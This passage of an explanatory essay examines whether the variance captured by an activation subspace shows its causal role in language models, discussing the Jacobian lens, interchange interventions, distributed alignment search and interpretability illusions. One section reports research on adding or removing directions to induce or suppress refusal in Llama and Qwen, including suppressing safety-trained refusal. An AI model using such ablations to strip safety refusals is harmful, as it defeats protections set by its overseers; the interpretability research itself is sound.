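In the GPT-2 experiment in the previous section, keeping only the 8 leading dimensions ruined the model's predictions. This may seem to show the same thing in a language model. Samuel Salfati of the company fraQtl AI Research reported the experiment in the April 2026 preprint *Variance Is Not Importance* and concluded that the high-variance directions are not the computationally important ones.

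The projections support only the conclusion that the dropped directions together matter a great deal. To show that the 8 leading directions are unimportant, one would have to remove them and keep the rest, or keep 8 others and get a better result. The preprint reports neither comparison, and almost any 8 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions might do as badly or worse. A few very large activations may also be inflating the variance of the leading directions, since two dimensions hold 90% of the variance after block 3.

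The preprint's other main evidence comes from Mistral 7B, an open language model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. Salfati used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for directions in two datasets that correlate as strongly as possible, to find the 128 directions at block 15 that best predict the activations at the final block. These directions overlapped by only 4% with the first 128 principal components. But if overlap means the fraction of squared length that vectors in one subspace keep when projected onto the other, two random 128-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 128/4,096, or 3.1%, on average. So the result suggests that the two sets of directions are almost unrelated, not that the predictive directions avoid the high-variance ones.

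A direction with only a 4% overlap with the top principal components can still get most of its variance from them. Suppose the first 128 components hold 90% of the variance, spread evenly among them, and the other 3,968 evenly share the remaining 10%. A direction with 4% of its squared length in the first group would get about 92% of its variance from that group, because each of those components varies so much more. This may help explain another of Salfati's results, that the canonical directions predicted the final block 23% better than the same number of principal components. If that is a relative figure, the principal components did about four-fifths as well, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's description of them as "almost completely uncorrelated" with the predictive directions.

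The preprint's finding that sensitivity is roughly uniform fits its conclusion even less well. If sensitivity were uniform, the 8 dimensions with 95% of the variance would also have 95% of the importance. Salfati instead infers that importance is "distributed broadly", which would require sensitivity to be higher where variance is lower.

The perplexities in the previous section are also evidence against uniform sensitivity. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average loss per token. If sensitivity were uniform and the disturbances small, the extra loss would be roughly proportional to the dropped variance, so dropping 0.1% instead of 1% would reduce it about tenfold. It fell only from 2.4 to 1.1. Either the low-variance directions are much more sensitive than Salfati found, or the disturbances were too large for this approximation, or both. Salfati measured sensitivity by adding a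 little noise along one direction at a time, while the projections removed hundreds of directions at once in each of six blocks.

### The Jacobian lens

A better-controlled comparison comes from Anthropic, which in July 2026 published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers looked for directions that affect what the model is disposed to say. They began with the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the coordinates of a later activation change with those of an earlier one, and averaged it over token positions and a thousand prompts:

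J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Here ℓ is the layer, t is the token position of the earlier activation, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A small push along the direction for "spider" raises the average score of that word now or later in the text. This method is called the Jacobian lens. The "J-space" is the set of all positively weighted sums of a small number of these directions (usually up to 25). The J-space part of an activation accounted for no more than 10% of the variance at any layer.

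In one experiment the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They represented each concept by the model's average-adjusted activation just before it answered a "Tell me about" prompt for that concept. They split this vector into its J-space part, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then swapped one concept for another using only one part at a time, with all changes rescaled to the same length. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

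Because of the rescaling, this experiment compares how sensitive the model is to each part, not how much each part contributes to ordinary behaviour. Without rescaling, a part with 6.5% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, and its effect would be correspondingly smaller. The directions were also chosen for their effect on words, so it is unsurprising that they affect which word the model says.

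Another experiment is less open to the second objection. It used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Swapping the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. For a fairer test, the researchers derived a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. The J-space part held roughly 10–15% of this vector's variance. Swapping that part produced the answer for the new concept on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through the J-space at later layers.

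The other 90% of the variance also has a causal role, however. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still did so in fluent Spanish, so the small component did not control its ability to write Spanish.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain why the lens can find directions with so little variance. They show that it favours directions along which a small change to the activations has a large effect that stays similar across later token positions and contexts. None of these properties depends on the variance of the activations, and they prove that a direction the lens selects may hold arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much variance.

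That shows only what is possible, and variance and sensitivity may be more closely related in real networks. When Ostrow and colleagues measured four open language models, pushes along principal components had surprisingly large effects compared with pushes along random directions. In one model, Qwen3-14B, the pushes along principal components matched the effects of the lens directions after the first five. The researchers tested only one layer in each model, but the results are some evidence that variance and sensitivity tend to go together in language models, and another reason to doubt that sensitivity is uniform.

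The lens can miss effects too, because averaging the Jacobian cancels those that change sign between contexts. For example, if f = x₁x₂ and the inputs are independent with mean zero, the gradient (x₂, x₁) averages to zero, so an averaged Jacobian would assign no effect to either input. The matrix C would detect both because it averages products of gradients. A direction outside the J-space may therefore have a strong context-dependent effect, so a low score on the lens is not evidence that the direction has no causal effect.

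### Features of the activations and features of the model

Variance is a statistic that researchers can compute from activations without looking at the rest of the network. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that all such statistics tend to reveal features of the activations, which describe how the data are arranged, when researchers want features of the model, which its computations use. The post applies this argument to PCA, individual neurons and sparse autoencoders.

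One of its examples applies to the shapes that researchers find with PCA. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, but in the training data the point (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve. The curve will appear in the activations because it was in the inputs, although no later computation depends on it. Similarly, a circle of weekdays in a model's activations could reflect how people write about weekdays, even if the model doesn't use the circle to answer questions.

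In another example, a layer of ten neurons helps compute x² from a number x. The next layer reads a single direction in the ten-dimensional activation. PCA will probably not pick out that direction, because the next layer's weights determine it and PCA uses only the activations. This is a stronger objection to interpreting individual components than to using a variance threshold. If the neurons had no bias terms (constants added to their inputs), all the activations would lie in one plane. The first two components would then hold all the variance and preserve the output completely, even if neither was the direction the next layer reads.

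The replies to *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* accept much of this but dispute how serious it is. One commenter pointed out that PCA on the gradients, instead of the activations, immediately recovers the direction in the x² example. This works for the same reason active subspaces do, since the gradient of a linear readout is its weight vector. Others argued that activations contain everything the later layers need, so they are a sensible place to start. The post's response acknowledged that it had no conclusive argument and gave this as the reason for "may be" in the title.

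Another disagreement is about what counts as a correct description. Suppose an analysis finds "red square" and "red circle" where the model represents colour and shape separately. One reader thought this would still be useful, because people can learn which concepts the model represents without knowing exactly how it divides them up. The authors replied that the same defence would justify reading off the raw neurons, which describe the activations perfectly but leave them uninterpreted. The description may not need to match the model's own to support a claim that a subspace can change behaviour, but the match matters much more for a claim that the model ordinarily computes with the structure a researcher has found.

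Several commenters suggested changing the feature and seeing whether the output responds as expected. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, takes a similar position. It grades claims about features by strength and reserves the strongest for cases where someone has intervened on the feature and measured the change in behaviour. The Apollo post granted that such tests provide some evidence that a feature is causal, but expressed doubt that they could distinguish the model's own feature from another direction close to it. If an output depends linearly on the activation along a single direction, pushing the same distance along another direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to it will still have 90% of the effect.

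## The view that the intervention decides, whatever the variance share

Researchers who take this view judge causal claims by the result of an intervention and treat the variance share as at most a hint about where to look. They accept that the complement of the subspace may hold information that matters, but they leave it unchanged and test only whether swapping the value in the subspace changes the output as a stated hypothesis predicts.

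### Causal models and interchange interventions

Under causal abstraction, the theory behind this view, a researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses two-digit addition as an example. Its causal model has a variable for the carry, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. Running the causal model on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 gives 32 instead of 42. The researcher then picks a subspace of the network's activation that might hold the carry and patches its value from the second prompt into the first, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If the subspace plays the role of the carry, the network should also answer 32.

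Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. They repeat it over many pairs of prompts and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (pairs where the patched network and the patched causal model give the same answer) / (all pairs).

Variance does not appear in the formula. Nor does it appear in a definition that Engels and colleagues give in an appendix to their weekday paper. For a fixed set of prompts, they call a subspace with projection P a representation space if

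answer((I − P)h + P h_source) = answer(h_source)

for every pair of prompts. The whole activation space always passes, so they look for the smallest subspace that does.

A subspace with 1% of the variance can pass such a test. In the previous section's readout, y = 0.1x₁ + 3x₃, the three components hold 90%, 9% and 1% of the variance. Assume that x₃ is always 1 or −1, that x₁ stays between −20 and 20, and that the network answers "yes" when y is positive. The first component then shifts y by at most 2 in either direction, while the third contributes 3 or −3, so the sign of x₃ determines the answer. Patching the third component alone therefore always produces the source's answer, which gives an IIA of 100%. Patching the other two components, which hold 99% of the variance, never changes the answer.

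Those two components would still score 50% on random pairs if "yes" and "no" were equally common, because half the time the source and destination already have the same answer. An IIA therefore means little unless we know how the researcher chose the pairs. In the addition task, a random source changes the carry only about half the time, so Mueller and colleagues chose pairs that require the output to change in half of the cases. They also excluded prompts that the model answers wrongly, so their scores describe the network only on prompts it answers correctly.

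The 1% result also depends on which output the researcher chooses. If the researcher cared about the size of y, and not just its sign, the first component would matter too. A high IIA therefore applies to one output, and doesn't show that the network doesn't use the other 99% of the variance.

### Distributed alignment search

IIA can score a subspace but cannot find one. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, looks for a subspace by optimising the effect of the patch. It works as follows:

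1. Choose a layer, a token position, a variable in the causal model and a number of dimensions k.
2. Start with a matrix R that has k columns of length one at right angles to each other. The columns span the candidate subspace.
3. Run the network on a source prompt, then on a destination prompt with the activation changed to h′ = h + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh).
4. Work out from the causal model which answer the patched network should give, and measure how little probability the network puts on it.
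5. Adjust R to raise that probability, without changing the network's own weights, and repeat over many pairs.
6. Measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

Since RRᵀ is a projection matrix, step 3 is an ordinary subspace patch. DAS differs from PCA only in how it selects the subspace. PCA maximises the variance inside it, and DAS maximises the predicted effect of swapping its contents.

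Feucht and colleagues used DAS in concluding that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition. They sampled 4,096 pairs of prompts per task and set aside 512 for testing. For months and weekdays, they tried subspaces of up to eight dimensions at every layer. At the last token, just before the layer 18 neurons, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with an IIA above 95%. Just after those neurons, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while a subspace for the answer reached 100%. The best subspaces for months and weekdays had eight dimensions, out of thousands in the residual stream.

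This suggested that layer 18 combines the two inputs, but did not show how. To find out, the researchers patched the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, using the subspaces that DAS had found for the two tasks. They expected the answer "February", the month that 14 corresponds to, which would be odd if the model were moving around a circle of months. The model gave the expected month about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. Patching in the other direction made it answer addition problems with the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never with a month. The model was also right on every month question whose sum was at most 12, but on only 55% of those where it had to wrap round to the start of the year. This difference would not exist on a true circle.

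To make training more stable, Feucht and colleagues started R inside the leading principal components that together held at least 90% of the variance. They then used the IIA to judge whether the search had succeeded.

With eight dimensions and activations of length 4,096, R has 32,768 entries, and DAS adjusts all of them to produce the behaviour the researcher wants. Testing on new pairs guards against memorising the training pairs, but it does not rule out a subspace that works through a pathway the network does not normally use.

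### The weekday and month circles

The weekday experiment predates much of this work and did not use DAS. Engels and colleagues reduced the activations at the weekday token to five principal components, keeping the number small to avoid overfitting. They then used linear regression to find the plane within those five dimensions where the seven days came closest to evenly spaced points on a circle. They did the same for the twelve months.

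To change Monday to Thursday, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to Thursday's ideal point on the circle, calculated from the label alone, and set the rest of the activation to its average. They ran 294 patches for weekdays and 1,584 for months on each of two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In early layers, patching the two-dimensional circle had almost the same effect as a full patch, especially for weekdays, and usually a larger effect than patching all five principal components. They show the comparison in graphs and do not give a single number for the recovered effect.

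This is good evidence that two dimensions are enough to change the answer when the rest of the activation is neutral, but weaker evidence that a fitted circle is better than principal components. The plane lies inside the five components, so patching all five also moved the activation to the new day's place in the plane. The circle's advantage must therefore have come from using ideal points or from averaging the rest of the activation. The PCA patch changed nothing outside the five components, so any trace of the original day there remained.

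Engels and colleagues also tried a plane that they had found with a sparse autoencoder, without fitting it to these prompts. They measured the average gap between the model's scores for the original answer and the new one, which is negative when the new answer scores higher. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the fitted circle had a larger effect (−2.58) than the autoencoder's plane (−2.01). When they reused both at layer 6, the plane still worked (−2.32) but the circle did not (0.03).

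A later experiment shows how an intervention can correct an impression from a plot. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B with explicit clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size as the clock times did.

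They then used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation along the circle hardly changed the predicted hour. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. As they moved the activation around the circle at an early layer, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. The circle seems to hold seven separate states, and evidence that patching one day for another works does not show that the points between them work too.

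### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give numbers where the weekday study gives graphs. They studied how the language model GPT-J represents the numbers 0 to 99, and found that the activations combine a straight line with several circles. For example, the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so part of the activation goes round a circle once every ten numbers. They approximated the activation for a number a by

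h(a) ≈ C B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

and called the resulting shape a generalised helix. C is a matrix that they fitted by linear regression after reducing the activations to 100 principal components. B(a) has nine entries, although sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number, so the helix really occupies eight dimensions.

To test causality, the researchers ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the whole activation at that number with the helix's value for the right number. This removes everything in the original activation that the helix does not describe. They measured how much the patch raised the model's score for the right answer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, and compared this with the effects of a full patch and of a patch using the first nine principal components of the real activation. They also repeated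 the test on other tasks. The percentages below are recovered effects calculated from their results, and they are approximate because each result comes from the layer where that method did best.

| Task | Full patch | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 (74%) | 7.21 (86%) |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 (83%) | 7.05 (95%) |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 (96%) | 4.55 (83%) |
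| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 (85%) | 5.16 (66%) |
| Whether a is odd or even | 0.98 | 1.00 (102%) | 1.11 (113%) |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 (71%) | 4.56 (68%) |

The helix cannot have captured more variance than the first nine principal components, yet it recovered more of the effect on addition and subtraction. This is direct evidence that capturing more variance does not guarantee a larger causal effect, even when the number of dimensions is about the same.

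But the principal components did better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the activations contain some structure the helix leaves out, which these tasks may use. The size of the recovered effect therefore depends on the task as well as the subspace, and nobody could have predicted from the variance alone which subspace would do better on each task.

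The addition result held up in several checks. The helix still outperformed PCA when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no causal relevance, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Ablating the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as ablating the whole activation, which supports the claim that addition needs that subspace.

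### Subspaces chosen by variance and by effect

The *RAVEL* benchmark (2024) tested whether five families of methods could change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. The best method in Llama 2 7B was a version of DAS trained on several objectives at once.

Mueller and colleagues included part of this test in their benchmark and added others. They first choose a set of axes for describing an activation, then choose which of those axes to patch. The axes may be the activation's raw coordinates, its principal components or the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each set, they train a mask to select the axes that give the highest IIA, so the mask can select a principal component with very little variance. DAS trains the axes themselves. The benchmark therefore compares sets of axes, and its PCA scores do not show how well the leading components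 would do.

The table shows selected results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each entry is the percentage IIA averaged over layers, with the best layer's IIA in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Raw coordinates | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, questions about colours | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position of the right option, questions about colours | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
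| Position of the right option, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carried one in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |

The whole activation contains all of the variance, yet it has the lowest average in every row except the first. In the continent test, for example, half of the questions are about the continent, and the patch should change the answer. The other half are about the city's country or language, and the answer should stay the same. A full patch replaces every attribute of the city, so it fails on many of the country and language questions. Isolating a variable therefore requires leaving out some of the variance. The full patch does well on the answer letter because there it only has to transfer the source's answer.

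How well PCA performs relative to DAS depends on the task. It almost matches DAS at finding the position of the right option in science questions, but falls far behind on the same variable in questions about colours. Mueller and colleagues suspect this is because they had only about 100 examples of the colour questions. PCA on 100 activations finds at most 99 directions with any variance, and in a space of thousands of dimensions these may miss much of what the model uses. DAS can use other directions if they improve the patch. With more examples, PCA's directions were nearly as useful as those DAS found.

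DAS's lead is expected, because it is the only method in the comparison that trains its axes on the quantity the benchmark measures. But it cannot find a variable that the model lacks. All methods did poorly on the variable for the carried 1, and on Gemma 2 2B their scores were no better than chance. The model may not carry at all, or it may store the carry in a form that no flat subspace can isolate. A low IIA therefore counts against the hypothesis, the chosen kind of subspace, or both.

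Later entries to the benchmark suggest that PCA's weakness may come partly from using one set of straight axes for all activations, and not only from ignoring what the model does next. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods that transform the activations nonlinearly were substantially better at finding variables. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions and describes each by its own local directions. It finds these without using the model's output, though a trained mask again selects which ones to patch. The method beat PCA and sparse autoencoders on the colour questions and the city attributes, and was often competitive with methods that use the output throughout.

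A ranking can also change with the kind of intervention. *AxBench* (2025) pushes a model towards a concept and uses a language model to rate, from 0 to 2, how clearly the resulting text contains it. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on this test, although *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform the baselines. The test rewards any direction that brings the concept into the text, even if it also brings in related concepts, which an interchange test on city attributes would penalise.

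### The dimensions needed to induce and to suppress a behaviour

Researchers who judge causal claims by intervention may still get different answers from two interventions on the same subspace. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many dimensions one needs to control whether a model refuses a request. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and distinguished two kinds of refusal. A model may refuse a harmful request because of its safety training, or refuse a harmless one because it was instructed to refuse everything.

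For each kind, they collected 200 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair associated with refusal and the other not, and took the difference between the two texts' activations. They extracted subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from these differences. To induce refusal, they added a combination of the subspace's directions to the activation. To suppress it, they removed the activation's component in the subspace, h′ = (I − P)h. They counted a response as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour and was still coherent.

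One dimension was enough to induce refusal and to suppress refusal that comes from safety training. For general refusal in Llama, adding directions worked better up to about three dimensions and then levelled off. Yet removing even five dimensions failed to suppress refusal in any of the four settings tested. In Qwen, removing more dimensions did affect refusal but also made the responses less coherent, so the subspace probably overlapped with directions the model needs for other things.

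The difference makes sense if a model can arrive at a refusal in several ways, because a three-dimensional subspace could then be enough to trigger a refusal without being necessary for every refusal. But the comparison is slightly uneven, because Wang and colleagues tuned the layer and strength of the added directions on separate data, while they removed directions from a fixed default range of middle layers. Tuning the removal too might narrow the gap.

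The same study gives another example of how variance can mislead. Suppose every pair of texts differed by the same vector, plus small random differences. The average difference would be a good direction for controlling refusal, but PCA subtracts the average before measuring variance, so it would find only the random part. Wang and colleagues compared PCA with two methods that keep the average: singular value decomposition, which is PCA without the subtraction, and k-means clustering, which returns the average when there is only one cluster. All three effectively controlled safety refusal in Qwen, but only the two alternatives did in Llama.

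## The objection that a successful subspace intervention can mislead

A patch can change a network's answer exactly as a hypothesis predicts without using the mechanism that normally produces that answer. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. It arises when the patched subspace combines two directions that are unrelated when the network runs normally.

### How a patch can move a dormant direction

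Let u and d be orthogonal unit vectors. The activation's position along u depends on some feature of the prompt, such as which of two names comes first, but moving the activation along u has no effect on the output. The direction d is dormant, meaning that the activation's position along d is the same for all ordinary prompts, but moving the activation along d would change the output.

Patching along u alone does nothing, because the output doesn't depend on u. Patching along d alone does nothing either, because the source and destination have the same value there. Now patch along the normalised sum, v = (u + d)/√2. If the source and destination differ by Δ along u, they differ by Δ/√2 along v, and the patched activation is

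h′ = h + (Δ/√2)v = h + (Δ/2)u + (Δ/2)d.

The activation has moved along d by half the feature's difference, to a position that no ordinary prompt produces. The output now depends on the source's feature, although neither direction normally carries the feature to the output. For a general mixture v = u cos α + d sin α, the movement along d is Δ cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the direction with the largest effect will tend towards equal parts of u and d.

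Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and outputs the third unit minus twice the second. The output always equals x. The third unit carries the signal, the second is dormant, and the first has no effect on the output. Suppose we patch from input 5 into input 1 along (1, −1, 0)/√2. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, −2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. A full patch also gives 5, so the recovered effect is 1, even though the third unit still has its original value.

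### A dormant direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in a language model, using unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeat one of the names, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small usually completes this one with "Mary". Earlier research found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to copy the other name. The neurons of layer 8 sit between these two groups of heads but seem to play little part in the task.

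The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the layer 8 neurons and another in the residual stream just after that layer, both at the last token. They trained each direction to make the model answer as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. They then patched between sentences that differed only in that order, and measured the percentage by which the model's preference for the right name over the repeated name fell. A fall of 0% means the patch had no effect, and a fall of more than 100% means the average preference reversed.

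| What the patch replaces | Fall in preference | Sentences where the preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All layer 8 neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

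The third row needs some explanation. The layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the matrix that converts the neurons' values into the layer's output must map at least three quarters of the neuron space's dimensions to zero. Any direction in the neuron space is the sum of a part that this matrix maps to zero and a part that it doesn't. If the second part already carries the feature, removing the first should make little difference, but the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Replacing all the neurons' values with those from the other sentence even made the model slightly more confident in its original answer.

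The residual stream direction passed the same tests. The early heads also write to it in ordinary runs, whereas the layer 8 neurons don't.

In another check, the researchers trained a direction on neurons with random weights and added the change it produced to the real layer's output. This reduced the preference even more than the original direction had. The effect therefore seems to depend on where the layer is in the network, not on anything the layer has learned.

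The illusion was stronger in an experiment on factual recall with the larger GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, the researchers trained a direction in one layer's neuron activations so that patching along it would replace one answer with the other. These patches often succeeded, but they stopped working when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the next matrix ignores. Patching all the neurons in the layer had a negligible effect.

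Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions to be common. A layer can pass a signal to a distant later layer through the residual stream without using the neurons in between. Those neurons still receive the signal, so some direction in their activations will correlate with it. Because there are so many neurons, some other direction can also write to what the later layer reads. Makelov and colleagues advise patching in the residual stream, where information cannot bypass the patch.

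### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and dispute the evidence. (Atticus Geiger is also an author of the 2024 conference version of the original paper.)

Wu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that there is no reason to expect a network to confine a feature to directions that affect its next layer. Natural variation usually extends into directions that don't affect that layer, so even a faithful direction will lose some of its effect when the part lying in them is removed. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. Yet Wu and colleagues calculate that removing this part leaves only 20% of the effect of patching the unit, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

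That figure depends on using the shorter vector left after removing part of a direction, without restoring its length to one. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Restoring the length removes the loss entirely for both directions, because what remains is the one direction that affects the output. Wu and colleagues wrongly say in a footnote that this would make the loss even larger. Neither form of the test correctly distinguishes the two directions in this network, which supports their conclusion that losing some of the effect doesn't prove an illusion.

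They also argue that one network can have several correct descriptions. A computation such as x − x + x copies its input, and one can say that either positive term does the copying. On this view, finding an unexpected direction that works is a discovery about the network.

Their empirical objections are harder to dismiss:

- The direction in the layer 8 neurons reversed the preference in at most 4.2% of sentences, in a model that gets about 92% right. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any structure. In their own study of a larger model, they had reached about 85% even on unfamiliar inputs.
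- The fall in preference can look large when nothing has changed in practice. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about 50%, but the model still gives the same answer.
- In the factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The only hypothesis this can confirm is that the patched model returns the source's answer, and the direction would probably fail on other facts.

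Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names and got almost the same results, with about 70% accuracy for the residual stream direction and 4% for the neurons. They concluded that DAS had correctly found the feature in the residual stream and not in the neurons.

Makelov and colleagues respond in their conference paper that changing a single component should rarely reverse the model's answer, because four heads write the signal and three others do most of the reading. A partial fall in the model's preference for that answer can therefore be a substantial effect.

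The two groups agree on most of the measurements but disagree about whether a patch that relies on ignored directions counts as an explanation. Such a patch does show that changing the subspace can change behaviour, but it is poor evidence that the model ordinarily uses the subspace. Giving the neurons exactly the values they would have with the names reversed doesn't weaken the preference at all, and the reply has no good answer to this. It remains unclear how often an illusion is strong enough to fool a careful researcher. A reversal rate of 4% would have persuaded few people, and the strong effects on facts came from directions that the researchers had tested only on the pairs used to train them.

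### Whether choosing by variance prevents the illusion

Choosing the subspace by PCA prevents this illusion if the dormant direction has exactly zero variance. Let S be the covariance matrix, so that dᵀSd = 0. No eigenvalue of S is negative, so this is possible only if Sd = 0. Let v now be a principal component with variance λ > 0, which means Sv = λv. Then

λ(dᵀv) = dᵀSv = (Sd)ᵀv = 0.

Since λ isn't zero, dᵀv must be zero, so d is orthogonal to v. A patch inside any set of such components adds only a combination of them to the activation, so it can't move the activation along d, whatever the source prompt or the size of the movement.

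The argument does not depend on the variance share and applies equally to a single component with 2% of the variance and a subspace with 95%. In the tiny network, the only component with positive variance is (1, 0, 1)/√2, and patching along it changes the third unit while leaving the second at zero.

However, requiring a direction to have high variance isn't enough. The misleading direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 holds 25% of the variance in that network because the first unit varies with the input. A rule that accepted any direction with more than, say, 10% of the variance would include it, even though it isn't a principal component.

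The variance must also be zero in the data used for PCA. Activations are constant along a direction that distinguishes French from English across English weekday prompts, but they vary along it across text in both languages. PCA on that mixed text may produce a component that combines language with weekday. Patching that component between two weekday prompts could then move the activation towards French.

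In practice, dormant directions usually have a little variance. If the variance along d is ε, then

ε = Σᵢ λᵢ(dᵀvᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over all components. No term is negative, so the squared overlap between d and a component with variance λ is at most ε/λ. This is small for the leading components, but it needn't be zero. With source and destination drawn independently from the data used for PCA, a patch of any set of components moves the activation along d by a mean square of at most 2ε. Two ordinary prompts differ along d by the same mean square, 2ε, so on average the patch moves the activation no further along d than a change of prompt would.

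Steering with a large multiplier can break this guarantee. Suppose a component has a variance of 100 and the nearly dormant direction d has a variance of 0.01, so their overlap can be as large as 0.01. Moving the activation one standard deviation (10) along the component then shifts it by up to 0.1 along d, which is also one standard deviation. Multiplying that movement by 15 can shift the activation by up to 15 standard deviations along d. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, mention patching experiments that multiply features by as much as 15.

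The guarantee can also fail for specially chosen pairs of prompts. Suppose the source and destination have the same position along d because a difference in a leading component cancels a difference in a discarded one. Patching the full activation preserves the cancellation, but patching only the leading component moves the activation along d.

### Directions trained for their effect

A researcher who reduces the dimensions with PCA and then searches the remaining subspace for the direction with the largest effect loses most of the protection. In the earlier example, the readout is y = 0.1x₁ + 3x₃ and the three components have variances of 90, 9 and 1. Suppose the source and destination differ only along the second component, by 6. The output doesn't depend on that component, so a full patch leaves it unchanged. But a patch along an equal mixture of the second and third components moves the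 third by 3, which is three standard deviations, and changes the output by 9.

The subspace in this example captures all the variance, so no variance threshold would have prevented the error. A higher threshold can make the error more likely, because it keeps more small components that the search can combine with large ones.

One warning sign is a patch that has a larger effect than the full patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. For small changes, the effect on an output f is the gradient times the change in the activation. With Δh = h_source − h, this splits into

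∇f · Δh = ∇f · PΔh + ∇f · (I − P)Δh.

The left side is the effect of the full patch, and the right side adds the effects of patching the subspace and its complement. If the full patch has a positive effect, the recovered effect exceeds 1 exactly when patching the complement alone would push the output back. This doesn't require the subspace to isolate the concept more cleanly. By this reckoning, the rest of GPT-2's layer 8 neurons must have pushed back by about 55 percentage points, which cancelled the learned direction's 46.7% and left −8%. (This is only a rough figure, since the formula ignores curvature.)

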